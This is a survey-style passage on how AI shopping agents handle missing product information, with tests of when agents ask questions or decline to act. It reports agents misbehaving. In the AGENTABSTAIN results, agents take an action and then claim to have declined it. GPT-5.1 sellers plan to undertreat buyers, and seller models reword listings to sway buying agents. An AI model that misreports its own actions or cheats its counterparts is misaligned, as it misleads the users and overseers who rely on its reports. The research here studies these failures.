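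In Pallais's theory, firms hire too few beginners when beginners can't compensate the firms for the risk. Shirt D's maker can compensate buyers by cutting the price. In the $30 example, any discount above $3 would make D the better choice for an agent that uses the estimate. A minimum-review filter excludes D whatever the discount, which removes the most obvious way for a new seller to get started. The agent's developer could also refund the $3 to users who agree to try a new product, at a cost of $60 for 20 ratings. Users should know about the arrangement, since the agent would otherwise be experimenting at their expense.

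### Fake reviews

All of this assumes that ratings come from real buyers, and many don't. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio found sellers recruiting fake reviewers in private Facebook groups and matched the products to their Amazon pages. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), they report that ratings and review counts rose briefly while sellers were buying reviews. After the sellers stopped, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, especially for young products. This suggests that most sellers who bought fake reviews had poor products, and that few were newcomers with good products trying to overcome the problem shirt D faces.

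Fake reviews weaken the case for a minimum-review filter. If a filter requires 50 reviews, a dishonest seller can buy them, while an honest newcomer has to wait for sales that the filter prevents. The filter also makes fake reviews more valuable, because reaching 50 puts the product in front of every agent that uses the filter.

Fake ratings can also distort the estimate. Suppose a shirt has 120 genuine ratings, half of them good, and its seller buys 80 fake good ones. The estimate rises from 0.52 to 0.70. Counting every rating as half a rating doesn't help, because the fake ones still make up the same share and the estimate is about 0.71. The agent has to find and remove the suspicious ratings, for instance by ignoring reviews without a confirmed purchase or checking whether complaints follow a sudden burst of praise. Neither check is reliable, since a seller can refund a fake reviewer's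 purchase. If the agent can't separate the real ratings from the fake ones, it should be less confident about well-reviewed products, which makes the gap between shirt A and shirt D smaller than their review counts suggest.

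## Experiments on AI agents that choose with incomplete information

When a listing omits the price, an AI agent may guess it from the name of the store. Song, Park and colleagues found signs of this in *Source Preference in the Wild*, an October 2026 study of 12 language models, most of them small or cheap, such as GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. The human shoppers in the earlier experiments also filled gaps with guesses, but an agent can make the same guess for every user who relies on it.

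### Filling a gap from the store's reputation

Song and colleagues gave the models 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers and let them search the web. Each search returned up to ten results, each with a title, a snippet and a web address. A separate model, which couldn't see where a result came from, marked which of the user's requirements each result met.

The researchers then compared results that met exactly the same requirements but came from different sites. Models also favour certain positions in a list, so the researchers reran each list in every rotation and compared two results only when they had appeared in the same position. All 12 models favoured some sites and avoided others. They all favoured Walmart, for example, but only two favoured Target. In the shopping tests, the models chose the same product text 19 to 65 percentage points more often under a favoured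 store's name than under an avoided store's.

This preference for certain sites can outweigh one of the user's requirements. The researchers also paired results so that one, the weaker, met one fewer requirement than the other, and looked at cases where the agent selected only one of them. When the weaker result came from a favoured site and the other from an avoided site, agents chose the weaker one 68% of the time (the median across models and types of search). They chose it 2% of the time when the sites were reversed and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

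The model that checked results against the requirements was given only titles and snippets, so it could mark a result as failing a requirement because the snippet didn't mention it. Some of the 68% may therefore reflect agents assuming that a favoured site met an unmentioned requirement, rather than overlooking a stated failure.

Song and colleagues tested missing information more directly with five of the models. The agent chose between two products that met the same requirements, one from a favoured store and one from an avoided store. In other versions of the test, the researchers gave both products the same acceptable price or added one of two instructions. These were a general instruction that the web address had nothing to do with the price, and a counter-assumption that the avoided store usually sells cheaply. The table shows how often each model chose the favoured store in each version.

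| Model | Nothing added | Same price added to both | General instruction | Counter-assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Adding the price weakened the preference in all five models, by 2.8 to 28.3 percentage points, so part of the preference probably came from guesses about the price. Some agents' stated reason for their choice was that the store usually had low prices. But with the price filled in, Qwen3.5-27B still chose the favoured store 94% of the time and Tulu 3 8B 59% of the time, whereas an agent with no preference would choose it half the time. The models may have been guessing about other attributes too, or they may favour these stores regardless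 of what is in the listing.

The general instruction barely changed the choices, while the counter-assumption cut the favoured store's share by 7.4 to 22.5 points. But the counter-assumption is a weak remedy because it replaces one unsupported belief with another and requires the developer to know which store the agent avoids.

An agent that behaves like this follows a fourth policy, inferring the missing information from the store's reputation. A developer who writes no rule for missing information may end up with this policy without noticing. The agent might accept shirt C, whose listing has no information about the cotton, if Walmart sold it, but reject the same shirt with the same listing at a store it has learned to avoid.

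An agent can reasonably use the store as evidence if its belief about the store is accurate and concerns the missing attribute. If 60% of one store's cotton shirts are organic and only 20% of another's are, the agent should start from those figures when it applies Bayes' rule. Choosing a favoured store 96% of the time doesn't prove that the agent is overconfident, because an agent that always picks the product more likely to have the desired attribute will do so even when the difference is tiny.

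Training can teach a model to favour a store by name, even when the store's product is no better than the alternative. Song and colleagues trained three small models to pick the better of two products, which they labelled with made-up store names. When one name appeared on the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that store 70% to 75% of the time between two equally good products. When the name appeared on the better product in only 20% of pairs, they chose it less than 29% of the time. An agent could learn to trust a real store in the same way because its products are generally good, and might then trust the store's claims about fibre origin, which the training never covered.

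Balanced training data reduced the models' preference for Amazon. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time. After training on pairs in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they chose Amazon about 50% of the time.

If many agents infer missing product information from a store's reputation, sellers will have less reason to publish that information. A favoured store gains little by publishing details that agents already assume are good. A new store has no reputation for agents to rely on, so it has the same problem as shirt D, which has no reviews.

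The missing-price test doesn't show whether agents rate a seller lower for omitting the price, because the researchers gave the price for both products or for neither. Another version could give the price for only one. A developer could also have a model play the receiver in the number game, where the right response to silence is known.

### Ratings, badges and wording

Agents also respond strongly to ratings and reviews. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store called ACES, which showed an agent eight products on one page. They randomized each product's position, price, rating and number of reviews, and which products had badges such as "Overall Pick". The October 2025 version reports results for three models, which are now old. The first two rows of the table are for a product the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

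| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of selection with a rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Chance of selection with an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Price increase that twice as many reviews would offset | 19% | 37% | 17% |
| Average gain in market share from a reworded description | 2.7 points | 5.6 points | 4.8 points |

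GPT-4.1 seems to respond much too strongly to review counts when a product already has plenty of reviews. Shirt A has 200 ratings, of which 180 are good. If it had 400 ratings with the same share good, the formula in the previous section would raise its estimated chance of satisfying a buyer from 89.5% to 89.8%. That increase is worth about 7 cents to a user who values a well-made shirt $30 more than a badly made one, but GPT-4.1 would accept a price $11 higher. A large number of reviews may also suggest that a seller is established, but that information is probably not worth $11.

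The ACES results don't show how the models would treat shirt D, which has no reviews. Allouah and colleagues' statistical model uses the logarithm of the review count, which is undefined at zero.

The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment on product descriptions. An AI model acting for a seller received the page, a list of the product's features, and each competitor's market share, then rewrote the description to appeal to the buying agent, under instructions not to invent features. Allouah and colleagues then repeated the same 200 shopping trips with the new text. In three quarters of the cases, market share didn't change significantly. In the rest it rose a lot, for example by 21.8 percentage points for a mousepad when GPT-4.1 was the buyer.

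The products stayed the same, so a fully informed buyer would have had no reason to switch. But these agents could see only the search page, not the individual product pages. The seller's model may have moved a real feature from the list into the description, in which case the agent was responding to new information. Or it may have described the same information more persuasively. The average gain doesn't separate these two effects, and a developer would want the agent to respond to new information but not to more persuasive wording. The developer could have the agent extract each attribute and its evidence into a table, then choose from the table without seeing the seller's prose.

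These figures may not hold for newer models. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row of the page to the top row, and several products' market shares changed substantially.

### Buyers that watch the price and miss the incentive

In ACES, the agent could see every attribute that the experimenters varied. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, March 2026) studied a harder case, in which buyers can't tell what they need. GPT-5.1 played four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the seller could tell which. A full treatment cost the seller $6 and solved either problem, while a cheap treatment cost $2 and solved only a small one. Each seller posted a price for each treatment. Buyers paid that price whether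 or not the treatment worked, and received $10 if it did. A buyer who stayed out of the market received $1.60.

With no rules, a selfish seller does best by giving everyone the cheap treatment and charging for the full one. A buyer who expects this has a 50% chance of a solution worth $10, so buying is worth $5 minus the price. That beats the $1.60 from not buying only if the price is below $3.40. In markets that lasted one round, sellers with no stated objective charged about $8 for the full treatment and planned to cheat every buyer. No buyer bought, which was the right decision because buying would have lost them about $3 each on average. Markets without rules worked only when Erlei and Meub told the sellers to maximise the combined payoff of seller and buyer. Those sellers charged less and hardly ever cheated, and nearly every buyer bought.

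When sellers were liable for curing whatever problem they found, every buyer bought, even at a price of about $8, because a guaranteed cure left them $2. Many sellers still charged for the full treatment after providing the cheaper one. An agent could check a shop's terms for the same protection, at least for attributes that buyers can verify after delivery.

A third version of the market shows what the buyers were paying attention to. Here buyers could see which treatment they had received, so a seller had to charge the price for that treatment. A careful buyer would compare the profit on each one:

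- Sellers with no stated objective charged about $4 for the cheap treatment and $7 for the full one. Their profit was $2 on the cheap treatment and $1 on the full one, so they had a reason to give everyone the cheap one. A buyer should have expected $5 − $4 = $1, which is less than $1.60. Every buyer bought.
- Sellers whose instructions were to maximise their own payoff charged about $5 and $9. They made $3 either way and had no reason to give the wrong treatment. An honest seller at these prices would have left the buyer with $3 on average. No buyer bought.

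In the first case, the buyers chose the lower prices and missed what those prices implied about the sellers, although they had all the figures they needed to see the problem. In the second case, the buyers refused to buy, which turned out well because those sellers planned to cheat even though cheating earned them nothing extra.

Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most buyers came into the market, but the sellers didn't become honest. In markets without rules, sellers who pursued their own payoff planned to undertreat nearly every big problem in every round. When buyers could recognise these sellers from one round to the next, the four buyers together earned an average of $55, less than the $160 they earned when the sellers were anonymous and the $102 they would have made by never buying. With sellers who had no stated objective, buyers earned more with recognition ($184) than without it ($103).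 Agents that have a seller's record evidently don't always use it well.

Human players in a similar experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) also cheated, but less uniformly. In markets with no rules and anonymous sellers, they undertreated 73% of the big problems, while GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated objective planned to undertreat almost all of them. Agents also concentrated their purchases on the cheapest seller. According to Erlei and Meub, sellers with at least one customer averaged three customers in the GPT-5.1 markets and about 1.5 in the human ones.

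A buying agent with the same habit would lean towards shirt C, the cheapest of the four at $18. To do better, it has to consider what the seller gains by leaving the information out. If organic cotton adds $3 to the cost of a shirt, a seller who uses ordinary cotton and lets buyers assume it is organic saves that $3, so the low price may be a sign of ordinary cotton rather than a bargain.

### A market where agents bought everything

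*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether a warranty makes sellers' claims more reliable. GPT-4o, an older model, played ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. A seller who passed off a low-quality product as high-quality made $6, compared with $4 for selling a real high-quality one, and the buyer lost $4. Buyers learned the true quality after the purchase and could then rate the seller.

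In one version of the market, ratings were the buyers' only protection. In the other, sellers could also offer a warranty by staking $8 on a claim of high quality. A buyer who received a low-quality product could then pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the $8. Sales made with false claims averaged 46 per run with ratings alone and 14 when sellers could also offer warranties. The reported sales and profits imply that the share of high-quality claims that were true rose from about 83% to about 96%.

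The agents bought every product on sale in both versions, including those whose sellers claimed high quality but offered no warranty. Together they had $600 to spend each round, and the stock never cost that much. A buyer with money to spare gains $4 if a claim is true and loses $4 if it is false, so the acceptance threshold is a 50% chance that the claim is true. Accepting every claim was a good policy because 83% were true, but only because the sellers were much more honest than they had a financial incentive to be.

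A seller who is sure of selling everything always earns more by cheating. Lei and colleagues show that a buyer who expected this would reject any claim of high quality that came without a warranty, and honest sellers would then offer a warranty on every high-quality product. The GPT-4o buyers did not pressure sellers to offer warranties in this way.

The reported totals also add up exactly if no buyer ever collected on a warranty. Unless the totals omit these payments, the remaining false claims either had no warranty or went unchallenged. The possibility of a challenge may have been enough to keep most sellers honest.

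### Defaults built into prompts and scores

The buyers' instructions may have made them more eager to buy. Lei and colleagues told each buyer to make one strategic purchase per round, although a later message let it choose whether to buy. The standard ACES prompt gave the agent no option to refuse, even when information was missing. It told the agent to select one product and explain how any missing information had influenced the decision.

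Other prompts change policy partway through. *Clearing the Fog* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, August 2026), a paper on training agents to search more thoroughly, gives the full instructions for a shopping agent that has ten steps to complete a purchase. For the first six steps, the agent must have no tolerance for incomplete attributes (default-to-exclude). From the seventh step on, it must buy the best imperfect product it has found (default-to-accept). The evidence standard therefore depends on how long the agent has been searching. An agent with these instructions would stop requiring proof that a shirt is free of an allergenic dye at the same step as it stopped requiring an exact shade of blue.

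The same prompt forbids the agent to open a product's description, features or reviews, because those pages have no options to click and might make it lose its place. A seller who mentions where the cotton came from would probably do so there, so the agent would treat the attribute as missing when it was only unobserved. Wadi and Ma found that agents skipped attributes that took effort to read, but here the developers required the agent to skip these pages.

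Training can also teach an agent to stop reading early. Guan and colleagues examined four agents trained by existing methods, and none spent much more than 1% of its actions on turning to the next page, going back or returning to the start. The human demonstrations used in this kind of training also contained almost no such actions. Guan and colleagues' own method encourages more searching, but it selects training examples with a score that subtracts the same penalty for every step, whether that step might settle a question about a dye or find a slightly nicer collar. A penalty based on the value of information would let the agent read for longer when the answer mattered more.

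These instructions make sense as a way to earn points. The agent was trained and tested in WebShop, a simulated store that scores each session between 0 and 1. One request was for a box of individually wrapped chocolate cereal bars for under $50. Two of the older agents bought a pack of white-chocolate fruit bars and scored 0.33, and another bought protein bars and scored 0.07.

A wrong purchase can't score less than zero, and under the prompt, running out of steps without buying counts as failing the task. If failure scores zero, an agent should buy the fruit bars even when it is certain they are wrong, because doing so scores 0.33. In the earlier formula, this makes the loss from a wrong purchase negative, so refusing is never worthwhile, however unlikely the product is to be right. An agent can't learn when to decline a product from a score like this. Declining would have to score higher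 than a bad purchase, by a margin that reflects how much the mistake would harm the user.

For the first stage of training, Guan and colleagues also kept only the examples with a full score. Under WebShop's scoring, those presumably all end in a purchase, so the agent would never see a case where buying nothing was the right decision.

*ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter score. It compares a model's recommendations with a list of products that people have checked against all the user's requirements, so unsuitable recommendations lower the result. In the February 2026 revision, 14% of GPT-5.2's recommendations were on the list, compared with 39% of those from human experts. The model was about as good as the experts at finding the listed products (26% against 25%) but much worse at leaving out others, which Tou and colleagues attribute to weak filtering. Some of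 the unlisted products may also have been suitable, but that would affect the experts' figures too.

Even this score gives an agent no credit for declining to choose, because every task has a list of suitable products and an empty answer includes none of them. Another score in the same benchmark averages the share of requirements that each product meets. A shirt in the right size and colour but in ordinary cotton instead of the kind requested would score two thirds, however much the user cares about the type of cotton.

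In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (September 2025), Sun, Lu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet imitate 40 real people who had shopped with Amazon's assistant, Rufus. The simulated shoppers added a product to the cart in 76 of 80 sessions, although another passage in the paper says they did so in all 80. It is hard to tell from tests like this whether an agent buys too readily or accepts products by default, because all the human participants bought something too. Some of the tasks also told the shopper to pick a product, while the others said to add one to the cart if they found one they wanted.

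A better test would include requests that no product can be shown to meet. For example, a user could ask for one of the four shirts in organic cotton for under $20. Only shirt C costs under $20, and its seller says nothing about the cotton, so an agent that buys it without asking accepts missing information by default.

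## Tests of when AI agents ask or decline to act

A shopping agent that earns points only for buying has no incentive to learn when to stop and ask. Some newer tests reward an agent for asking a good question or for declining a task it shouldn't carry out. However, most of them leave out details about what the user wants, and few leave out information that only the seller has.

### Asking only when the answer is worth the trouble

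The method developed by Dong and colleagues turns the value-of-information calculation into a routine that a language model can run during a conversation:

1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It writes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is, and re-estimates the probabilities as if it had received that answer. It then works out how good its best choice would be.
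4. It averages these results and subtracts how good its best choice is now. The difference is the value of the question.
5. If the best question is worth more than the cost of asking, the model asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old, on four tasks. The models had to guess an animal, diagnose a patient, predict which flight a user would choose, and shop in WebShop for a user whose request left out details. The rival methods included never asking, always asking a fixed number of questions, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. Their method matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the rivals to each setting.

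The new method's main advantage is that it takes the stakes into account. A correct diagnosis earned ten times as much as a correct guess in the animal game. In one pair of examples, a rule that stopped at 90% confidence asked 17 questions about the animal, though the model's guess was already right by question 8. The same rule stopped after nine questions about the patient, with the wrong diagnosis. The new method stopped sooner on the animal and asked 13 questions about the patient. A buying agent should likewise ask more questions about a buyer's dye allergy than about the shade of blue they want.

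The gains in shopping were small. Each purchase scored between 0 and 1, minus a penalty for every question. With a penalty of 0.01, GPT-4.1 scored 0.60 using the method and 0.54 without asking anything. With a penalty of 0.05, it scored 0.52 using the method, slightly worse than if it had never asked. In the guessing tasks, Gemini also did worse than simpler rules at the two highest penalties. An agent with accurate probabilities wouldn't lower its average score by asking only questions it expected to be worth the penalty, so the models were probably overestimating how much their questions would help.

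### A cap of one to three questions

A fixed limit on questions is a cruder approach. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6, on customer service for a retailer, an airline and a telecom company, and on shopping in WebShop. A simulated user began with a vague request, such as "Find me milks & creams", and revealed a dietary need or a price limit only when the agent asked. Without a limit, agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session.

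| Cap | Cut in the cost to users | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The last column better measures the loss from a cap. Agents that never asked anything already earned much of the reward, so the share of total reward understates the harm caps do.

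The cost to users depends on the quality of the questions as well as their number:

cost of a question = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Here r is how easy the question is to read, out of 20, and v is how worthwhile it is, out of 10. Another AI model gives both scores. A question that scores 16 and 8 costs 1.4 units, and the worst possible question costs 3. A question is worthwhile only if it passes four tests:

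- The user hasn't already given the answer.
- The agent can't find the answer with its tools.
- The agent needs the answer to do the task.
- The user can supply the answer.

The fourth test rules out asking the user whether shirt B's cotton is organic, but the agent can still ask whether they would accept not knowing in order to save money. Under the second test, it should search the certifier's register before asking anything.

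Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. When they saw a difference, they judged the conversation with the higher cost score more tiring 75% of the time. A ranking based only on how worthwhile the questions were did almost as well (74%), but one based on the questions' word count did little better than chance (57%). However, the annotators were reading transcripts, not being interrupted themselves.

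A cap on questions has to be built into the software. When Zhang and colleagues just told models to ask sparingly, the burden on users fell by only 16%. The right cap also depends on the model, because some models ask more useful questions than others. In the telecom tasks without a cap, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and scored 5.5 reward points higher than when it never asked. GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 questions and scored 31.9 points higher.

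In WebShop, the bigger problem was that agents failed to ask questions they should have asked. Each simulated shopper held back about seven requirements, and even agents with no cap on questions learned only 31% of them. A cap of one question would also be dangerous if the agent used it to ask about the colour of a shirt and then couldn't ask about an allergy.

### Why the two studies disagree

Zhang and colleagues also built their own version of the value-of-information rule. It required about 4% more user attention than unlimited asking and earned less reward (47.4 points compared with 49.4).

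Loopholes explain some of this. The rule checked clarifying questions but let through suggestions and requests for confirmation. In the customer service tasks, it also let a rejected question through if the model was still proposing one after two revisions. But Zhang and colleagues closed these loopholes in a later experiment with three GPT models, in which every agent had the same cap. Agents with the rule still scored 4.6 points lower than agents without it, with the same burden on the user.

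A more important difference is that the original rule estimates how much an answer would improve the agent's final choice, while the later version estimates how much it would raise the probability of the agent's best guess about what the user wants. The later version allows a question if the expected rise is more than about 27 percentage points. In a guessing game the two measures are closely related, because only a correct guess earns anything.

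In shopping, how much an answer raises the agent's probability of being right can differ greatly from how much it matters to the user. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that the user isn't allergic to a dye. Asking could raise that probability by at most five points, so the later version would block the question, even if a reaction would be as bad for the user as losing $8,000. If the user is equally likely to want navy or black, asking raises the probability of choosing the right color by 50 points, so the later version would allow the question even if the user hardly cared about the color.

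The tasks differed too. In three of their four tasks, Dong and colleagues gave the model a known list of options, such as 100 animals or 15 diseases. Zhang and colleagues' models had to generate the user's possible needs themselves, and their estimates were poor. Among the questions that the rule approved, the estimated value did not correlate with the judging model's assessment of their worth. WebShop, the only task in both studies, is also where the original method gained least from asking.

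Zhang and colleagues stress that their results apply to their own version of the rule. Nobody has yet tested the original rule on their customer service tasks. Until someone does, a developer has reason to trust the calculation when the probabilities come from data, such as a traced sample of shirts, and to be wary when the model generates them without data. In that case, a cap combined with the four tests is a reasonable substitute.

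### Agents that should have declined

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether 17 models refrain from acting when they should. In each of its 263 pairs of tasks, the second task differs from the first by one change that makes it wrong to go ahead. For example, the second might ask the agent to send "the patient's record" to an email address without saying which patient. An agent scores on a pair only if it completes the first task and either refuses the second or asks about it. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

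The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, the models passed 81% of the tasks they should have completed and 59% of those they should have declined. Two of the eight categories are especially relevant to missing product information.

| Model | Missing parameter | Conflicting evidence | All eight categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 36.7% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 40.0% | 59.4% |
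| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9% | 26.7% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 30.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 43.8% | 16.9% | 33.0% |
| Average of all 17 models | 51% | 28% | 46% |

A missing parameter is a gap in the user's order, such as a shirt with no size. Conflicting evidence means that two sources disagree, or that a source contradicts the user. The airline whose pages gave two different refund rules is an example, so this category is close to what a buying agent faces with an indeterminate attribute. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories, and every model did worse on it than on missing parameters. Models did better, averaging 56%, when a tool they needed stopped working. An agent may therefore cope better with a certifier's register that is offline than with one that contradicts the seller.

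When agents should have declined, they simply went ahead in 20% of runs. In another 18%, they stopped without properly telling the user why. In 2.6% (115 runs), they took the action and then said they had declined. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A buying agent would make the same mistake if it paid for shirt B and then reported that it couldn't verify the cotton.

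Among failures where the problem came up during the task, 74% happened after a tool had already shown the agent the problem. Agents also weren't noticeably more cautious when the task would change something, such as sending money, than when it only called for a report. Developers therefore shouldn't expect a model to be more careful at checkout. It would be safer for separate software to check the evidence before the agent can pay, like the trigger that stopped every purchase on weak evidence in Shimizu and colleagues' study.

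The newest models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-6-Astra, which performed strongly in the question-cap study, wasn't tested. Newer models may do better, but models haven't improved steadily at declining tasks. Across earlier generations, Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by declining more accurately, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks and worse at declining them. Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model, so differences of a few points mean little.

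### Hidden preferences and hidden facts

In most of these tests, the user has the missing information and will give it if the agent asks. But nobody in the conversation knows how shirt B's cotton was grown, so an agent could learn to ask good questions about size and budget and still ask the user whether the cotton is organic.

Zhang and colleagues built an agent that checks each question it plans to ask against a record of what the user has already said. This reduced the burden on users by another 13%, mostly by removing questions that weren't worth asking. In WebShop, though, the agent sometimes mistook options listed on a product page for things the user had requested, and so skipped questions it needed to ask. A buying agent should keep separate records of what the user said, what the seller said and what an outside source confirmed.

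Written rules can cover some of the gap. Yang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RealWorldShop*, describe a test with 3.28 million real products and simulated customers. The instructions for the shopping agent tell it to:

- ask when an essential detail, such as size or budget, is missing;
- recommend a product only if evidence in the catalogue supports it;
- say so when that evidence is incomplete, and ask for the missing information;
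- ask an impatient customer at most one question before moving on.

The third rule doesn't specify whom to ask. If a customer wants a digital piano that works with their old speaker, the agent can ask them which speaker they have. For shirt B, it would have to ask the seller or the certifier.

Few cases in the test challenge that rule. When Yang and colleagues created the customers, they turned requirements that the catalogue couldn't support into preferences the customer might give up. That avoids impossible shopping trips, but it also removes most cases where a customer insists on organic cotton and no seller provides any evidence. Their full system succeeded in 82% of sessions, compared with 71% for the best rival, but this doesn't show how it would handle a seller who gives no information.

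Shimizu and colleagues came closer, because some of their listings left out the attribute the shopper cared about. A developer could extend their approach with the paired design. In one version of a task, the shirt's listing has a valid certificate number. In the second, it has none, and the user's instructions don't say whether that matters. In the third, it also has none, but the user has said that the seller's word is enough. A good agent would buy in the first and third versions and ask in the second, so an agent that always asks or never asks would fail the test.

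### When users stop reading the question

Even a well-chosen question doesn't help if the user approves without reading it. A high approval rate, like the one Anthropic reported for its coding tool, doesn't prove that users aren't reading, since careful users would also approve nearly every request if nearly every request were fine. A developer could test for this by occasionally showing consenting users a mock purchase that clearly breaks their own conditions and counting how many reject it.

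None of the tests above measured fatigue in real users. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work, and Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to the twentieth question as to the first. In *RealWorldShop*, an AI model played the customers. Impatient, sceptical or hurried customers abandoned 27% to 32% of sessions, compared with 12% to 19% for easier-going ones, though these figures partly reflect the model's instructions. The agent asked questions slightly less well in abandoned sessions than in others (1.25 out of 2, compared with 1.43), but it was much worse at remembering what the customer had said (0.23 compared with 0.98). This suggests that forgetting an answer may annoy people more than asking the question.

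In the earlier cotton example, asking helps only if users read the question at least 59% of the time. The agent didn't know whether ordinary cotton would leave the user $2 or $32 worse off than shirt A, and asking was worth $1.86 if the user read the question. If the user says yes without reading, the agent buys shirt B in both cases. Compared with buying shirt A without asking, users in the $2 case then gain $3.71 on average, and users in the $32 case lose $9.14. With both kinds of user equally common, the average loss is $2.71.

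### A rule agreed once

With a standing rule, the agent needs the user's attention only once, at a time when they are more likely to give it. The user who thinks ordinary cotton makes a shirt worth $10 less could agree to this rule: "For everyday clothes, accept the seller's word on organic cotton if it saves me at least $5." The $5 minimum suits this user because a 43% chance of losing $10 in value costs $4.29 on average. The agent could then buy shirt B instead of shirt A without asking, which would gain the user $3.71 on average each time.

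The rule can fail when a purchase is unusual. Suppose some of the shirts are presents for a friend who campaigns against pesticides, and the user would be $32 worse off if one of these were ordinary cotton. Each time the agent follows the rule and buys a present like shirt B, the user loses $9.14 on average. If answering a question takes $1 worth of the user's attention, and the user always reads it, asking every time is better than following the rule only when more than about 11% of purchases are exceptions like this. Another option is to add to the rule that the agent should ask about presents, provided it can identify them.

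There is little direct evidence on how well such rules work over many purchases. The memory in Zhang and colleagues' agent lasted for only one session, and Liu and colleagues list users' own preferences about when an agent should ask as a topic for future work. The price limits in Shimizu and colleagues' study suggest that a rule should depend on information available to the agent, such as the saving, the type of product and whether there is a certificate number. A phrase like "when you're reasonably sure" leaves the amount of evidence required up to the model.

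Rules also go out of date. If more sellers of ordinary cotton start writing "organic", the 57% chance falls and a $5 saving is no longer enough. The agent should tell the user when its estimate has changed enough to affect the rule, and keep a list of purchases made under the rule.

### Two ways to ask about shirt B

Suppose shirt D has sold out and the agent has found no certificate for shirt B in the register or on the maker's website. A bad question would be:

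> "This shirt is listed as organic cotton, but the claim is unverified. Can you confirm it's organic and that you'd like to go ahead?"

The user can't confirm anything about the cotton. The message also combines two requests and leaves out the price and the alternative. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, even a perfectly clear question carries a penalty of 2 units if it has no value, twice the penalty for a clear and fully worthwhile one. A "yes" would do further harm if the agent recorded it as confirmation that the cotton was organic.

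A better question would be:

> "The $22 shirt's seller says it's organic, but I found no certificate. The $30 shirt has a valid one. Which would you like, or neither?"

This passes all four tests if the user hasn't already said how much proof they want. If the agent has data on similar claims, it could add that about six in ten turn out to be true. It should leave the figure out if it would be a guess.

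If the user picks the $22 shirt, the agent can then ask, "Should I do the same whenever it saves you at least $5?" It should wait for the first answer because users find a message with two decisions harder to answer and are more likely to approve it without thinking.

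## What online stores publish and what could supply the rest

A buying agent wouldn't have to ask anyone about shirt B if the store's page had the answer. In October 2026, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues reported how often store pages answer simpler questions, such as what the full price is. Their benchmark sends the same kind of order to many stores, whereas tests of shopping agents usually send many agents to the same store. A gap in the benchmark's results therefore reflects what a store published or whether it allowed the software access.

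### Four purchases that nobody could confirm

The researchers first tried one order each at an airline, a resort, a hotel, and a subscription service that ships hardware. Every order had seven conditions: the right item, the right dates or version, a total within budget, availability, an acceptable cancellation or return rule, a named seller, and a way to complain. A condition counted as determinate if the store's own pages showed whether it was met.

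A condition can be determinate without being met. If a page says "no refunds", the refund condition is determinate, but it isn't met for a buyer who wants a refund. To confirm a purchase, the agent needs all seven conditions to be determinate and met, but it can reject the purchase after one clear failure. It can therefore save effort by starting with conditions that are easy to check and likely to fail.

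| Store | Conditions settled (of 7) | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 6 | Whether cancelling within 24 hours returns the whole fare |
| Resort | 6 | Tax on the nightly rate |
| Hotel | 5 | Whether a nightly fee applies on the chosen dates, and the cancellation terms |
| Subscription service | 3 | Hardware price, shipping and tax, and refund terms for anything but the hardware |

The researchers couldn't confirm any of the four purchases from the published terms. They could reject only the resort's offer, because of its cancellation rule. A store could fill the gaps with a sentence or two, and none of the seven conditions was as hard to check as the origin of a shirt's cotton.

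### Two stores with the same score

De Valois-Franklin and colleagues also scored each store out of 100, using 20 weighted tests of whether an agent could reach, understand and act on its offers. The hotel and the subscription service both scored exactly 50 when the software announced itself as a bot. But the hotel had blocked the software from nearly everything, so tests carrying only 15% of the weight produced a result there, compared with 90% at the subscription service.

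To show the difference, the researchers report two missingness bounds with each score. If C is the share of the weight with a result and L is the share that passed, then

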